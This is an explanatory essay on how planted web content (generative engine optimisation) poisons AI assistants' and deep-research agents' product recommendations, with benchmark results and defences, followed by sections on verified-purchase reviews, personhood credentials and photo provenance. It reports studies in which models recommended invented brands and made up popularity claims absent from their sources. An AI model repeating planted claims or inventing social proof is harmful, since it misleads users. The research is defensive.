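Suppose someone asks an assistant for a good robot vacuum cleaner. The assistant turns the question into one or more searches, and a search engine returns pages. A language model then reads some of those pages, writes an answer and cites a few of them. The answer depends on what the model learned in training and on which pages the search returned.

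None of these steps tests whether a page is true. The search engine looks for pages that match the question, often on well-known websites. A reference shows only that a page exists and perhaps that it contains the claim. No one checks that the pages have different authors, either. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites the cybersecurity professor Li Chaozhuo, who says a model can't reliably determine whether agreement between websites reflects a real consensus.

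Getting this wrong can make a huge difference. Suppose again that an honest writer praises a good product 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If ten independent pages all praise a product, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one paid author wrote all ten and would have praised anything. The factor falls to

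(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 4.1,

which is little more than the factor of 3 from a single honest page. Twenty such pages would be worth even less, about 2.1, because twenty honest writers would probably have included someone who disliked the product. An assistant that treats ten pages as ten witnesses can therefore be wildly overconfident, even if paid campaigns are fairly rare.

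### Honest and deceptive optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI assistants will cite it or recommend what it promotes. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims for a higher place in a list of links. Much GEO is honest. A hotel that clearly states its prices and opening dates helps assistants answer correctly, and a guide from Google (2026) advises website owners to offer useful, original content.

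Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, distinguish benign from malicious GEO by the limits people observe, since both use the same techniques. Inventing customers or posing as an independent reviewer is plainly deceptive. An accurate article that a company paid for without saying so is harder to judge. Readers might trust the article less if they knew about the payment, but they can't learn about it from an assistant's summary if the article doesn't mention it.

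A GEO vendor has to get a page into the search results and then make it influence the answer. Wen and colleagues point out that most academic experiments assume the page is already in the results and measure only its influence. Such experiments show how assistants treat planted pages, but not how easily a vendor can get assistants to read them.

Caixin Global reports that some Chinese vendors charge listed companies about 50,000 yuan a quarter to influence what AI assistants tell investors about the companies' earnings. The vendors guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask will get the company's preferred version.

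### The Apollo-9 wristband

China Central Television demonstrated deceptive GEO in its annual consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026, using a fictitious smart wristband called the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), the wristband's supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life".

City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes how an industry insider entered invented details about the Apollo-9 wristband into a generative engine optimization (GEO) program, which wrote more than a dozen articles and posted two of them. Two hours later, an AI assistant repeated the articles' claims when asked about the Apollo-9. Over the next three days, the insider published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and customer testimonials. Two assistants then listed the wristband when asked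 to recommend a health bracelet.

The first result isn't very surprising, because a search for a made-up name will find only what its inventor has written. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who exploited the same lack of other sources with a single web page about which technology reporters were best at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within a day. The second result is more worrying, because the Apollo-9 was competing with real bracelets with genuine reviews. But two successes can't show how often the method works without a count of failures.

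The insider said the articles had to be numerous and varied because assistants compare sources. CGTN (2026), part of the same state media group as the broadcaster, reports that some vendors also plant false information about their clients' rivals.

*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two AI companies played down the findings. ByteDance said its assistant Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's claim may be true, but a model that reasons well can still recommend a product that doesn't exist if the pages it relies on are false.

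### Invented brands in real search results

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested the problem more systematically with a benchmark called FORGE. They chose 225 real products in 15 categories, wrote a shopper's question for each, ran a live web search and saved the first ten usable pages. In some of the saved pages, they replaced only the main brand's name with an invented one, so a fake phone appeared with a real phone's reviews. They then gave the pages to 12 models and counted how often the answer recommended the fake. No answer recommended a fake in the 275 trials with unaltered pages.

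When Luo and Chen altered the top three pages, every model recommended some of the fakes. The table shows how often six of them did.

| Model | Phones and computers | Restaurants | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 66.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3% | 80.0% | 51.6% |
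| Ministral 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 73.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 22.8% | 81.7% | 42.7% |

Each category contains only 15 products, so the figures in the first two columns are rough. Still, the gap between phones and restaurants is large, and it probably reflects how much information the models already had about each category. Luo and Chen had six of the models name brands without any web pages. They measured agreement between each pair of models as the number of brands both named divided by the number at least one named. The more the models agreed on the brands in a category, the less often the fakes succeeded (a correlation of −0.65). A model that can name the main phone makers has some basis for rejecting a new one, but it may have little information about restaurants in Shenzhen. Users are also likely to need the most help with choices like the restaurant one.

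A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time if it was the first search result. In any lower position, it fooled models only 1–4% of the time. The tests used six models that anyone can download and covered only electronics and home appliances, which the models knew relatively well. One page might therefore do more harm in a search for restaurants. The first result was also the easiest for outsiders to write, since 52% of first results came from sites where any account holder can post, compared with 23% of all results.

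FORGE gives the attacker large advantages by putting the fake at the top of the results and removing the real brand's name from the altered pages. When Luo and Chen left the real brands in place and added a paragraph praising the fake, the attack was weaker on average. However, they didn't try to find the most persuasive wording. They also didn't test people, many of whom might believe the same pages. The main test was in Chinese, but the results don't seem specific to that language, because eight of the 12 models scored within 10 points of their Chinese rates in a smaller English version.

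### Why reasoning made things worse

Letting a model work through a problem at length before answering can make it more likely to recommend a fake. Luo and Chen tested two fairly small models with this reasoning switched on and off. With it on, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake 18 percentage points more often, and GLM-4.6V-Flash 9 points more often.

A model that answers immediately may rely on brands from its training data, while one that reasons first spends longer on the retrieved pages, which the attacker controls. Comparing those pages doesn't help much when the top three all give the same false name. More thorough reasoning might help, since models' reasoning was about six times as long when they identified and rejected the fake as when they recommended it. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning catches fakes, because a model may write more when the evidence conflicts with what it learned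 in training.

The models also invented social proof. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a fake brand of screen protector and suggested it was popular, with phrases such as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese forum). The altered pages contained no such claims. Phrases of this kind were between 1.5 and 11 times as common in answers that recommended a fake as in those that didn't. If someone posts such an answer online, a later search could return it as another source.

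### Deep research often returns to the same pages

Deep-research agents run many searches to write a long report with references, but they can retrieve many of the same pages for different questions, which can give a single planted page more influence than the number of searches suggests. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants, to three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users post content, most often Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

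User-posted content made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% in those by OpenAI's Deep Research. Outsiders can see only what these commercial agents cite, so OpenAI's agent may read more of this content than it cites.

To test whether poisoning was feasible, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the open-source agents' search results and added a short recommendation for something fictitious, without changing the live web. The chance that a report mentions the fake is

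*P*(mentioned) = *P*(page retrieved) × *P*(mentioned, if page retrieved).

With one altered page per topic, the first factor ranged from 57% to 76% across agents, and the second from 38% to 51%. Overall, 22–37% of reports mentioned the fake. When the agents read whole discussion threads, the added text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 30–53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread mentioned the fake.

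The attack hardly worked on two topics about food supplements because the agents rarely retrieved user posts for them. In a separate test of 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit, 10% of reports mentioned a made-up compound.

The open-source agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. Real moderators might also delete a planted post before a search engine finds it. But moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements responded to publicity about an early draft of the research by changing how they moderate, and said people were already attempting such attacks. Nobody has measured how well those attempts worked.

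### A commercial network in China

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial GEO operation. They first paid a vendor to publish two articles about a company they had made up, and this identified two accounts that certainly carried paid content. They then listed the other brands those accounts promoted and searched three Chinese publishing platforms for other accounts that wrote about those brands. They added an account to the network if it was recently active and promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Each new account could lead to more brands and more accounts.

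The search found 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion, nearly all for ordinary goods and services. On the video site Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so the articles were probably meant more for search engines and assistants than for people. Ranked lists and buying recommendations made up 16% of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025.

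The researchers ordered two of the articles themselves, but had to infer which other content was paid for. In a check of 72 accounts, their rule for identifying accounts in the network included 60 of the 65 that a person judged to be in it, but also five of the seven judged independent. The total therefore probably includes some independent accounts, and it omits any network accounts that the search didn't reach. The evidence of coordination is stronger. The median smaller client on Bilibili was promoted by more than one account in 61.5% of the weeks in which it was promoted at all, compared with 29.4% expected by chance.

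The researchers then asked nine assistants from China and the United States for recommendations in nine categories that the network's clients were targeting. The share of cited pages that came from the network depends on what one counts.

| Pages counted as the network's | Share of 1,580 cited pages |
|---|---|
| Published by a known network account | 4.5% |
| Also pages whose title or byline matches the network's | 7.2% |
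| Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The 20% includes genuine coverage, so it is an upper bound. All three shares would presumably be lower for questions no client was targeting. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited known network accounts most often, at 18%, largely because it drew on Baidu's own publishing platform.

Wenxin's answers about road bikes show how one campaign can look like a consensus. In two of three attempts, it described a hierarchy of makers called "one king and four queens", with one of the network's clients as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 mentioned the client's brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Tang and colleagues traced 1,185 promotional articles about this client to 188 accounts. Google's AI Overviews handled the claim better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's "king" label to commercial promotion.

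It is less clear how much the network changes what assistants recommend. In a second set of questions, assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the category's leading brand in 68%. Some clients may have been named because they were already popular, and those with more articles were not named more often. Buyers of GEO therefore have a reason to doubt their vendors' guarantees. But assistants do seem to recommend the vendors themselves. In 21 of 25 answers about which GEO companies were good, they named at least one that the network promotes.

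### Which defences work?

Researchers have measured several defences, and none stops planted pages without a serious drawback.

| Defence | Effect on fakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to be sceptical (Luo and Chen) | Recommended 10.5 points more often | No benefit to set against it |
| Allowing only brands the model could name without searching (Luo and Chen) | 95% removed | 68% of genuine recommendations lost |
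| Requiring a brand to appear on four of ten pages (Luo and Chen) | 90% removed | 63% of genuine recommendations lost |
| Moving user-posted pages to the end (Luo and Chen) | Success rate cut from 50.4% to 42.1% | No genuine recommendations lost |
| Blocking user-posted sites (Zhang and colleagues) | Blocks fakes posted on those sites | About two fewer sources per report |

The instruction to be sceptical told models to distrust unfamiliar brands and give weight to agreement between sources. Luo and Chen think the instruction backfired by making models consider a brand they would otherwise have passed over. Giving weight to agreement may also have hurt, because the three altered pages agreed with one another.

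Requiring four pages looks effective partly because Luo and Chen altered only three. A vendor with dozens of accounts could easily supply a fourth. The assistant should require more independent authors rather than more pages.

Blocking user-posted sites barely changed the quality of one agent's reports, which fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But an AI model did the scoring, and its scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking forums would also miss copies on news portals and other sites. Most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested reached the network's articles mainly through such copies.

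Tracing common authorship is more promising, but nobody has measured its effect on assistants' answers. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants merge near-identical articles and not count pages from coordinated accounts as independent evidence. An assistant could merge copies without deciding whether they were deceptive, since ten copies of an honest press release are also only one source. Signs of coordination may also last longer than any particular wording. The share of the network's Bilibili articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December to 18% by September, after the March broadcast, but accounts went on posting about the same clients together. Vendors could respond by using more accounts and spacing out their posts, but that would raise their costs.

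Wen and colleagues want assistants to disclose commercial influence in their answers. This would help with articles labeled as sponsored, but an assistant can't pass on a label that the author left out. Content credentials could identify a page's publisher and still not reveal who paid for the page.

AI companies have mostly announced rules and filters without publishing evidence of their effects. Google now lists attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the May change clarified existing rules and added no new ones. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao filters its sources in several layers, according to Caixin Global, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

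DeepSeek announced on 17 October that its new search service for developers would filter out GEO manipulation (寻空, 2026, *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*). Tang and colleagues began testing DeepSeek's assistant two days later and found that it cited fewer pages linked to the network than any other assistant they tested. They had no earlier measurement for comparison, so this may have nothing to do with the filter.

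One expert suggests in Caixin Global that users ask a second assistant, but it may draw on the same pages. Official records are harder for a seller to fake. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advice company in the network was reliable, some answers cited articles defending it, but 19 of 25 mentioned that regulators had penalised it.

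## What does proof of purchase show about a review?

A shop's sales records are also hard for outsiders to fake, and review sites use them to check that a reviewer was a customer. The check shows that a purchase took place, but someone may still have paid for the praise, the reviewer may not mean it, or ChatGPT may have written it.

### From an order to a label

A shop can verify a review on its own website by checking it against the order record, which shows which account bought which product, when and for how much. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company adds a "Verified Purchase" label after checking that the reviewer bought the item on Amazon and paid a price available to most of its shoppers. People who bought the item elsewhere can still post a review, but without the label. A site like Trustpilot doesn't handle the sale, so it relies mostly on companies to invite their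 customers or on customers to send in proof of purchase.

A platform can then give verified reviews more weight in a product's score or show them more prominently. When Amazon introduced AI-written review summaries, it said they would use only reviews from verified purchases (Fortune, 2023). *The Relationship Between Disclosing Purchase Information and Reputation Systems in Electronic Markets* (Kokkodis and Lappas, 2016) found that verified reviews of cameras ranked about seven places higher than comparable unverified ones.

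Readers may not value a verified-purchase label as much as platforms do. *What Happens When Platforms Disclose the Purchase History Associated with Product Reviews?* (2026) found that after Amazon began showing which reviewers had bought the product, verified reviews received fewer helpfulness votes than unverified ones. The suggested reason is that readers may suspect buyers of bias, since people buy things they already expect to like.

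### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

The classic evidence that verification deters fake reviews comes from hotels. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared TripAdvisor and Expedia using October 2011 data on 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months, which cost money and left a credit card record.

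The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that could mean the sites had different users. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap varied with the owner's incentive to fake reviews. A fake review helps only the hotel it praises, but a company caught faking can suffer at every hotel it owns, so an owner with one independent hotel has less to lose than a company with forty.

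The average hotel had about 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews there than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour.

These figures are differences between types of hotel, so they leave out any faking that all hotels did equally. The method also assumes that TripAdvisor's users didn't like small independents more than Expedia's users did. That preference could explain the extra praise, but not easily the extra complaints about the hotels next door. The figures are good evidence that hotels faked more reviews where reviewers didn't need a booking. They don't show how many fakes got onto Expedia, because the method uses Expedia's reviews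 as the benchmark.

Verification may discourage fakes even when it is optional. *Optional purchase verification in e‐commerce platforms* (Kokkodis, Lappas and Kane, 2022) analysed 336,043 book reviews and found fewer fakes after a platform introduced an optional check. Most of the fakes had been positive, so average ratings fell. Someone could still post a fake review without buying anything, but a review without a "verified" label presumably looked more suspicious once other reviews had one.

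### Refunds for verified reviews

Sellers can get round purchase verification by refunding the buyer. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers this way.

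A seller posted a picture of a product and asked for reviews. To avoid detection, the seller told recruits to find the product on Amazon by searching for certain keywords instead of following a link. Each recruit bought it at the normal price, waited about ten days, posted a detailed five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Many recruits never opened the product. Because the refund happened outside Amazon, these purchases would pass both checks that Amazon describes, and the reviews carried the "Verified Purchase" label.

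After recruitment began, the number of new reviews a week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rose too, but more advertising or lower prices could also have caused that. To separate out the effect of the reviews, Sherry He and colleagues looked at a short period when Amazon deleted many reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before that period missed most of the benefit. Comparing them with other products in the scheme showed that the bought reviews increased sales.

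When sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, which suggests that the bought reviews had misled many genuine customers. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. Half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers had often finished recruiting reviewers long before the deletions.

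### The price of a fake purchase

The price of the product is a poor guide to what a fake purchase costs, because the seller gets most of that money back. The formula used by Sherry He and colleagues is

cost = *m* + *P*(*t* + *q* + *a*) + *k*,

where *m* is the cost of supplying the product, *P* is its price, *k* is the reviewer's commission, and *t*, *q* and *a* are the shares of the price lost to sales tax, PayPal and Amazon. The table leaves out tax and PayPal's fee and uses made-up but plausible figures. It assumes that the seller recruits an outside reviewer for the first two products and uses its own software to buy the third.

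| Cost to the seller | $30 household item | $30 software subscription | Web service at $0.001 a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $8.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Shipping | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Platform's 15% fee | $4.50 | $4.50 | Under $0.01 |
| Reviewer's commission | $6.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| AI-written text | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| Total | About $23.50 | About $10.50 | Under $0.02 |

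Most sellers in the Facebook groups also offered to cover sales tax and PayPal's fee. Sherry He and colleagues used rates of 6.56% and 2.9% for these, which would add $2.84 to the cost of faking a review of the household item.

A genuine sale of that item earns the seller $12.50 after goods, shipping and Amazon's fee, so a fake review pays for itself if it brings in about two extra customers. In Spence's terms, verification has raised the forger's costs, but perhaps not above what the forger gains. Verification also does less to deter sellers of shoddy products with high markups. Sherry He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. With an 8% Amazon fee and no commission, a fake review breaks even after 2.4 extra sales for the $15 product, compared with 8.1 for the $20 one.

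Verification does more to deter fake complaints than fake praise. To post a verified complaint about a rival's $30 item, a seller has to pay the rival $30, including $12.50 in profit. Returning the item would reduce the cost, but frequent returns might attract attention. Any customers the complaint puts off may also go to a different competitor. A verified complaint is therefore usually harder to dismiss as fake than verified praise.

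### Verified reviews since ChatGPT

The hotel and refund studies both used data from before language models were widely used. AI doesn't remove most of the cost of faking a purchase of a physical product. It could reduce the commission, because the recruit no longer has to write anything, but the household item would still cost the seller $17.50 with no commission.

The later evidence mostly fits this. Lerman and colleagues found that unverified ratings on Trustpilot fell relative to verified ones after OpenAI released new models. On Amazon, nearly all the reviews that Pangram's software flagged as AI-written were labeled verified purchases, which confirms that the label doesn't mean a person wrote the review. But Spero doesn't give the percentage for human-written reviews, so it is unclear whether AI-written reviews are more or less likely than others to have the label.

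The refund trade has also survived. Osborne reports that brokers have kept up as platforms have improved their detection. In *Behind the scenes*, Amazon says that more than 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews, but it doesn't explain how it could know this.

Amazon's incentives are mixed, since it collects its fee on fake purchases too. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, used a model of Amazon shoppers to estimate what would happen without fake reviews. They concluded that fake reviews hurt shoppers, take sales from honest sellers and ultimately harm Amazon, but that platforms have limited incentives to police them. Most of the harm to shoppers came from worse purchases. Distrust of reviews also led shoppers to make mistakes, but it largely offset that harm by weakening the advantage of highly rated products, which increased price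 competition.

### Digital services that cost almost nothing

The table shows that faking verified purchases costs far less when the product costs nothing to supply. A thousand fake verified purchases would cost $23,500 for the household item and less than $20 for the web service. Charging more for the service wouldn't help much, because a seller who buys from itself gets the money back. The only deterrent is the money that goes to someone else, such as platform fees or taxes. This problem will matter more as AI agents pay one another for small services.

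A platform could instead charge for each rating. *Trusted Ticket Systems and Applications* describes a scheme where users buy a ticket before they rate someone, and cites research on how high transaction costs must be to prevent ballot stuffing (flooding a system with fake votes). But *Blockchain-based Ecommerce It's an Evolution NOT a Revolution* (2025) points out that such fees fail if the forger gains more than the fee. If a fake rating is worth $5 to a seller, the fee has to exceed $5, and hardly any honest customer would pay that to review a service that costs a tenth of a cent.

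*BlockChain I/O* (2023) describes a marketplace designed to counter self-dealing by pooling buyers' orders and making sellers compete to fill them. A fake buyer may then have to buy a real item from an honest seller. The design seems best suited to interchangeable goods, and a dishonest seller might still win its own fake orders by underbidding the others.

### Who can't get a verified review?

Verification also excludes people with something important to report. A restaurant may turn away a customer in a wheelchair, who then has no bill to show. Someone living next to a badly run holiday flat has never booked it, and a person injured by a defective gift didn't buy it. A fraudulent shop may steal someone's card details without recording an order. Expedia's rule would exclude a guest who booked directly with the hotel or stayed there seven months ago.

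People who never bought a product can still post an unverified review on Amazon, but a summary based only on verified purchases leaves it out. This is a serious gap for oversight, because some of the worst conduct harms people who never became customers.

Companies can also choose which customers to invite, which may partly explain why verified reviews on Trustpilot are so much more positive than unverified ones. Suppose a company has 700 satisfied customers and 300 dissatisfied ones, and one in ten invited customers writes a review. If the company invites everyone, 70% of the reviews will be positive. If it invites all the satisfied customers but only 100 of the others, the figure rises to 87.5%. That score is misleading even though every review is genuine and verified, and the company has spent nothing on fakes. A platform could prevent this by taking the full list of orders and sending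 the invitations itself, as long as the company can't leave anyone off the list.

### Receipts that hide the buyer

Ordinary verification requires the platform to know who the buyer is, and a seller can often work out who wrote a complaint. Buyers who fear retaliation may say nothing. Full anonymity would protect them, but would also make it easier for sellers to pose as customers.

Schaub, Bazin and colleagues (2016), in *A trustless privacy-preserving reputation system*, propose a way to prove a purchase without revealing which one. The method relies on a blind signature, which lets a seller sign a token without seeing it. The buyer's software first creates a new digital key and converts it into a number, *m*, which will serve as the token. It then multiplies *m* by a disguise based on a random number *r* and sends the seller

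*m* × *r*<sup>*e*</sup>,

where *e* is part of the seller's public key. All the calculations keep only the remainder after division by another public number. The seller signs by raising what it receives to a secret power *d*. The two powers cancel out for *r*, which leaves

*m*<sup>*d*</sup> × *r*.

The buyer divides by *r* to get *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on a number the seller has never seen. The buyer later posts a review with this token, and anyone can check the signature using the seller's public key. The system accepts each token only once. The seller can tell that one of its customers wrote the review but not which one, though it could probably guess if it had only three customers that month.

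The seller issues the tokens, so it can also issue them to itself. Schaub and colleagues deal with this by deducting digital coins from the seller's account for every review it receives. Honest sellers therefore also pay for their reviews, including the bad ones. This is a research design, and no major review site appears to use it.

A buyer could also prove a purchase without the seller's help. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains how "web proofs" produce a signed record of what a website sent over an encrypted connection. A customer could use one to show that an order appeared in their shop account, and some versions can hide the other details on the page. A web proof would help a buyer whose seller refused to give a receipt, but it wouldn't show whether the seller had secretly refunded the order. The software exists, but large review sites don't seem to accept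 these proofs.

Signed receipts are closer to everyday use. They are available in the software for x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service automatically within its request. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* calls them the equivalent of "Verified Purchase" for the open web. If a seller turns the feature on, its server signs an offer stating the price, then signs a receipt after payment and delivery. The buyer can attach the receipt to a review. The receipt includes the buyer's digital wallet address, so the reviewer is pseudonymous at best, and anyone who links that address to a person can identify the reviewer.

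These receipts also depend on the seller's cooperation. A server that takes the money and returns an error doesn't issue one, so the cheated buyer has only the signed offer and a record of the payment. A server that delivers rubbish can still sign a receipt confirming delivery. In the basic set-up, the seller publishes its signing key on its own website, and if it later removes the key, people may be unable to confirm that old receipts are genuine. x402 points sellers who want a more permanent record to outside services.

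Another proposal, *x402 STARK Receipt Format Extension* (2026), would let people check a payment's amount and other conditions offline, without contacting the company that processed it. It is an individual draft from May 2026 that expires on 22 November, and is not an adopted standard.

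## Can proof of personhood or provenance restore trust?

A receipt shows that somebody bought a product, but not whether a hundred buyers are a hundred people or one seller with a hundred accounts. To find out, a review site has to check whether each author is a distinct person. It may also want to know where a review's text and photographs came from and, if an AI agent wrote the rating, who is responsible for the agent. A scheme that does one of these checks can leave the others undone. For example, a verified person can still post a forged photograph, and checking that photographs are genuine doesn't reveal whether one person posted them from forty accounts.

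### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real, distinct person, without naming that person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system could work. The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a human in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a private organisation. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, so it checks that the applicant is real and hasn't already had one from it, perhaps using a passport, a tax number or a body scan. The credential expires or requires a fresh check from time to time, so a stolen one eventually stops working.

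When the person joins a review site, their phone proves that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym. Adler and colleagues don't prescribe one design, but in a common approach the phone keeps a secret number that even the issuer never sees, and calculates

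pseudonym = *H*(secret number, name of the site),

where *H* is a function that anyone can calculate but nobody can run backwards. Someone who signs up twice at one site produces the same pseudonym both times, so the site can refuse the second account. Another site gets an unrelated pseudonym, and the two sites can't match them even if the issuer helps.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person. This lets one person hold several credentials, but only a few. If a site accepts *k* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can open at most

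*k* × *a*

accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, a thousand fake reviewers would require credentials from at least 334 people. Bans would also work better, because a banned person who tried to return with the same credential would produce the same pseudonym.

The credential doesn't show who uses the account afterwards. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge wherever a site sets no limit on accounts. People at these farms would verify accounts and hand them to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each.

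### World ID in 2025 and 2026

The best-known working system is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. People enrol at a spherical scanner called the Orb. According to the project's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the person's face and eyes, turns the images into an iris code, checks that the person has never enrolled before, and sends the encrypted images to their phone.

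World's headline user counts can mislead. In April 2025 the project reported 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million belonged to people who had visited an Orb. By February 2026 World had nearly 40 million app users and over 17 million verified people, according to Biometric Update. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts the April figure at 17.9 million sign-ups, about 1.1 million of them in North America.

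For comparison, more than 23 million people posted their first Trustpilot review in 2025. A review site that required World ID today would therefore lose nearly all its reviewers. World has instead signed up services such as the dating app Tinder, and is developing a tool that helps artists reserve concert tickets for verified people.

Its newest product, World ID for Zoom, became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that it compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears next to the participant. One check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. A review site could use a similar selfie check to make borrowed credentials harder to use, but many customers would probably not take a selfie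 to rate an everyday purchase.

### Photographs with a signed history

Provenance is a checkable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. C2PA (2025) calls these records "content credentials".

Suppose a customer photographs a cracked kettle with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records that it created the picture and calculates a short code from the file's contents, which would change if anyone altered the picture. It then signs the record and the code with a secret key. If the customer crops the picture in a compatible program, the program adds its own signed record and lists the original as an "ingredient". A review site's software can recalculate the code, check the signatures, and check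 whether each signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, file conversion and most uploads remove the record from a picture. Platforms routinely resize pictures, and few sign a new record of the change. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and find it through an invisible watermark or by matching the picture itself. A review site could also check the original file before resizing it, but that won't help if the customer sends a copy that has already passed through a messaging app.

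A missing record is therefore weak evidence of fakery. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a site could deter people from removing records only by treating missing ones as suspicious. That would be unfair to honest customers until nearly every camera and editing program supplied records.

A provenance record that survives can also be wrong. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, replaced the date on one signed image and the location on another without the checking software detecting either change. The location could be changed because the standard lets cameras store such details outside the protected part of the file, so that people can remove them for privacy. A photographer also showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's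 checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while a rival tool reported it as invalid. Some signed pictures became impossible to verify within about a year because their certificates expired, which is a problem for reviews that stay online much longer.

C2PA has adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions, but its April 2026 version addressed none of the remaining ones. Some weaknesses lie in the cameras. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, concludes that ordinary offline cameras can't provide high-confidence records and recommends protected hardware inside the device.

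### Why typed text is harder

A camera's signature on a photo can be evidence that the scene existed, because the camera's sensor responds to the scene. Typed text has no equivalent, since a keyboard produces the same letters whether a customer is describing their own kettle or copying ChatGPT's description of one that doesn't exist.

Text can be signed. C2PA's latest specification covers plain text, and the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* hides the signed record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. The signature can show who signed a review and whether anyone has changed it since, but not who composed it. AI companies could watermark the text their models write, but Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark. They also report that detection works less well on short texts,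 and the Amazon reviews described earlier averaged 30 words.

Even a perfect provenance record for a photograph supports only part of a review. It can't show that a kettle was cracked when it arrived, or that the customer didn't photograph a printed fake. Signed photographs would help most with complaints about visible faults, such as mould in a hotel room, and hardly at all with a claim that a plumber was rude.

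### Tying agents to someone responsible

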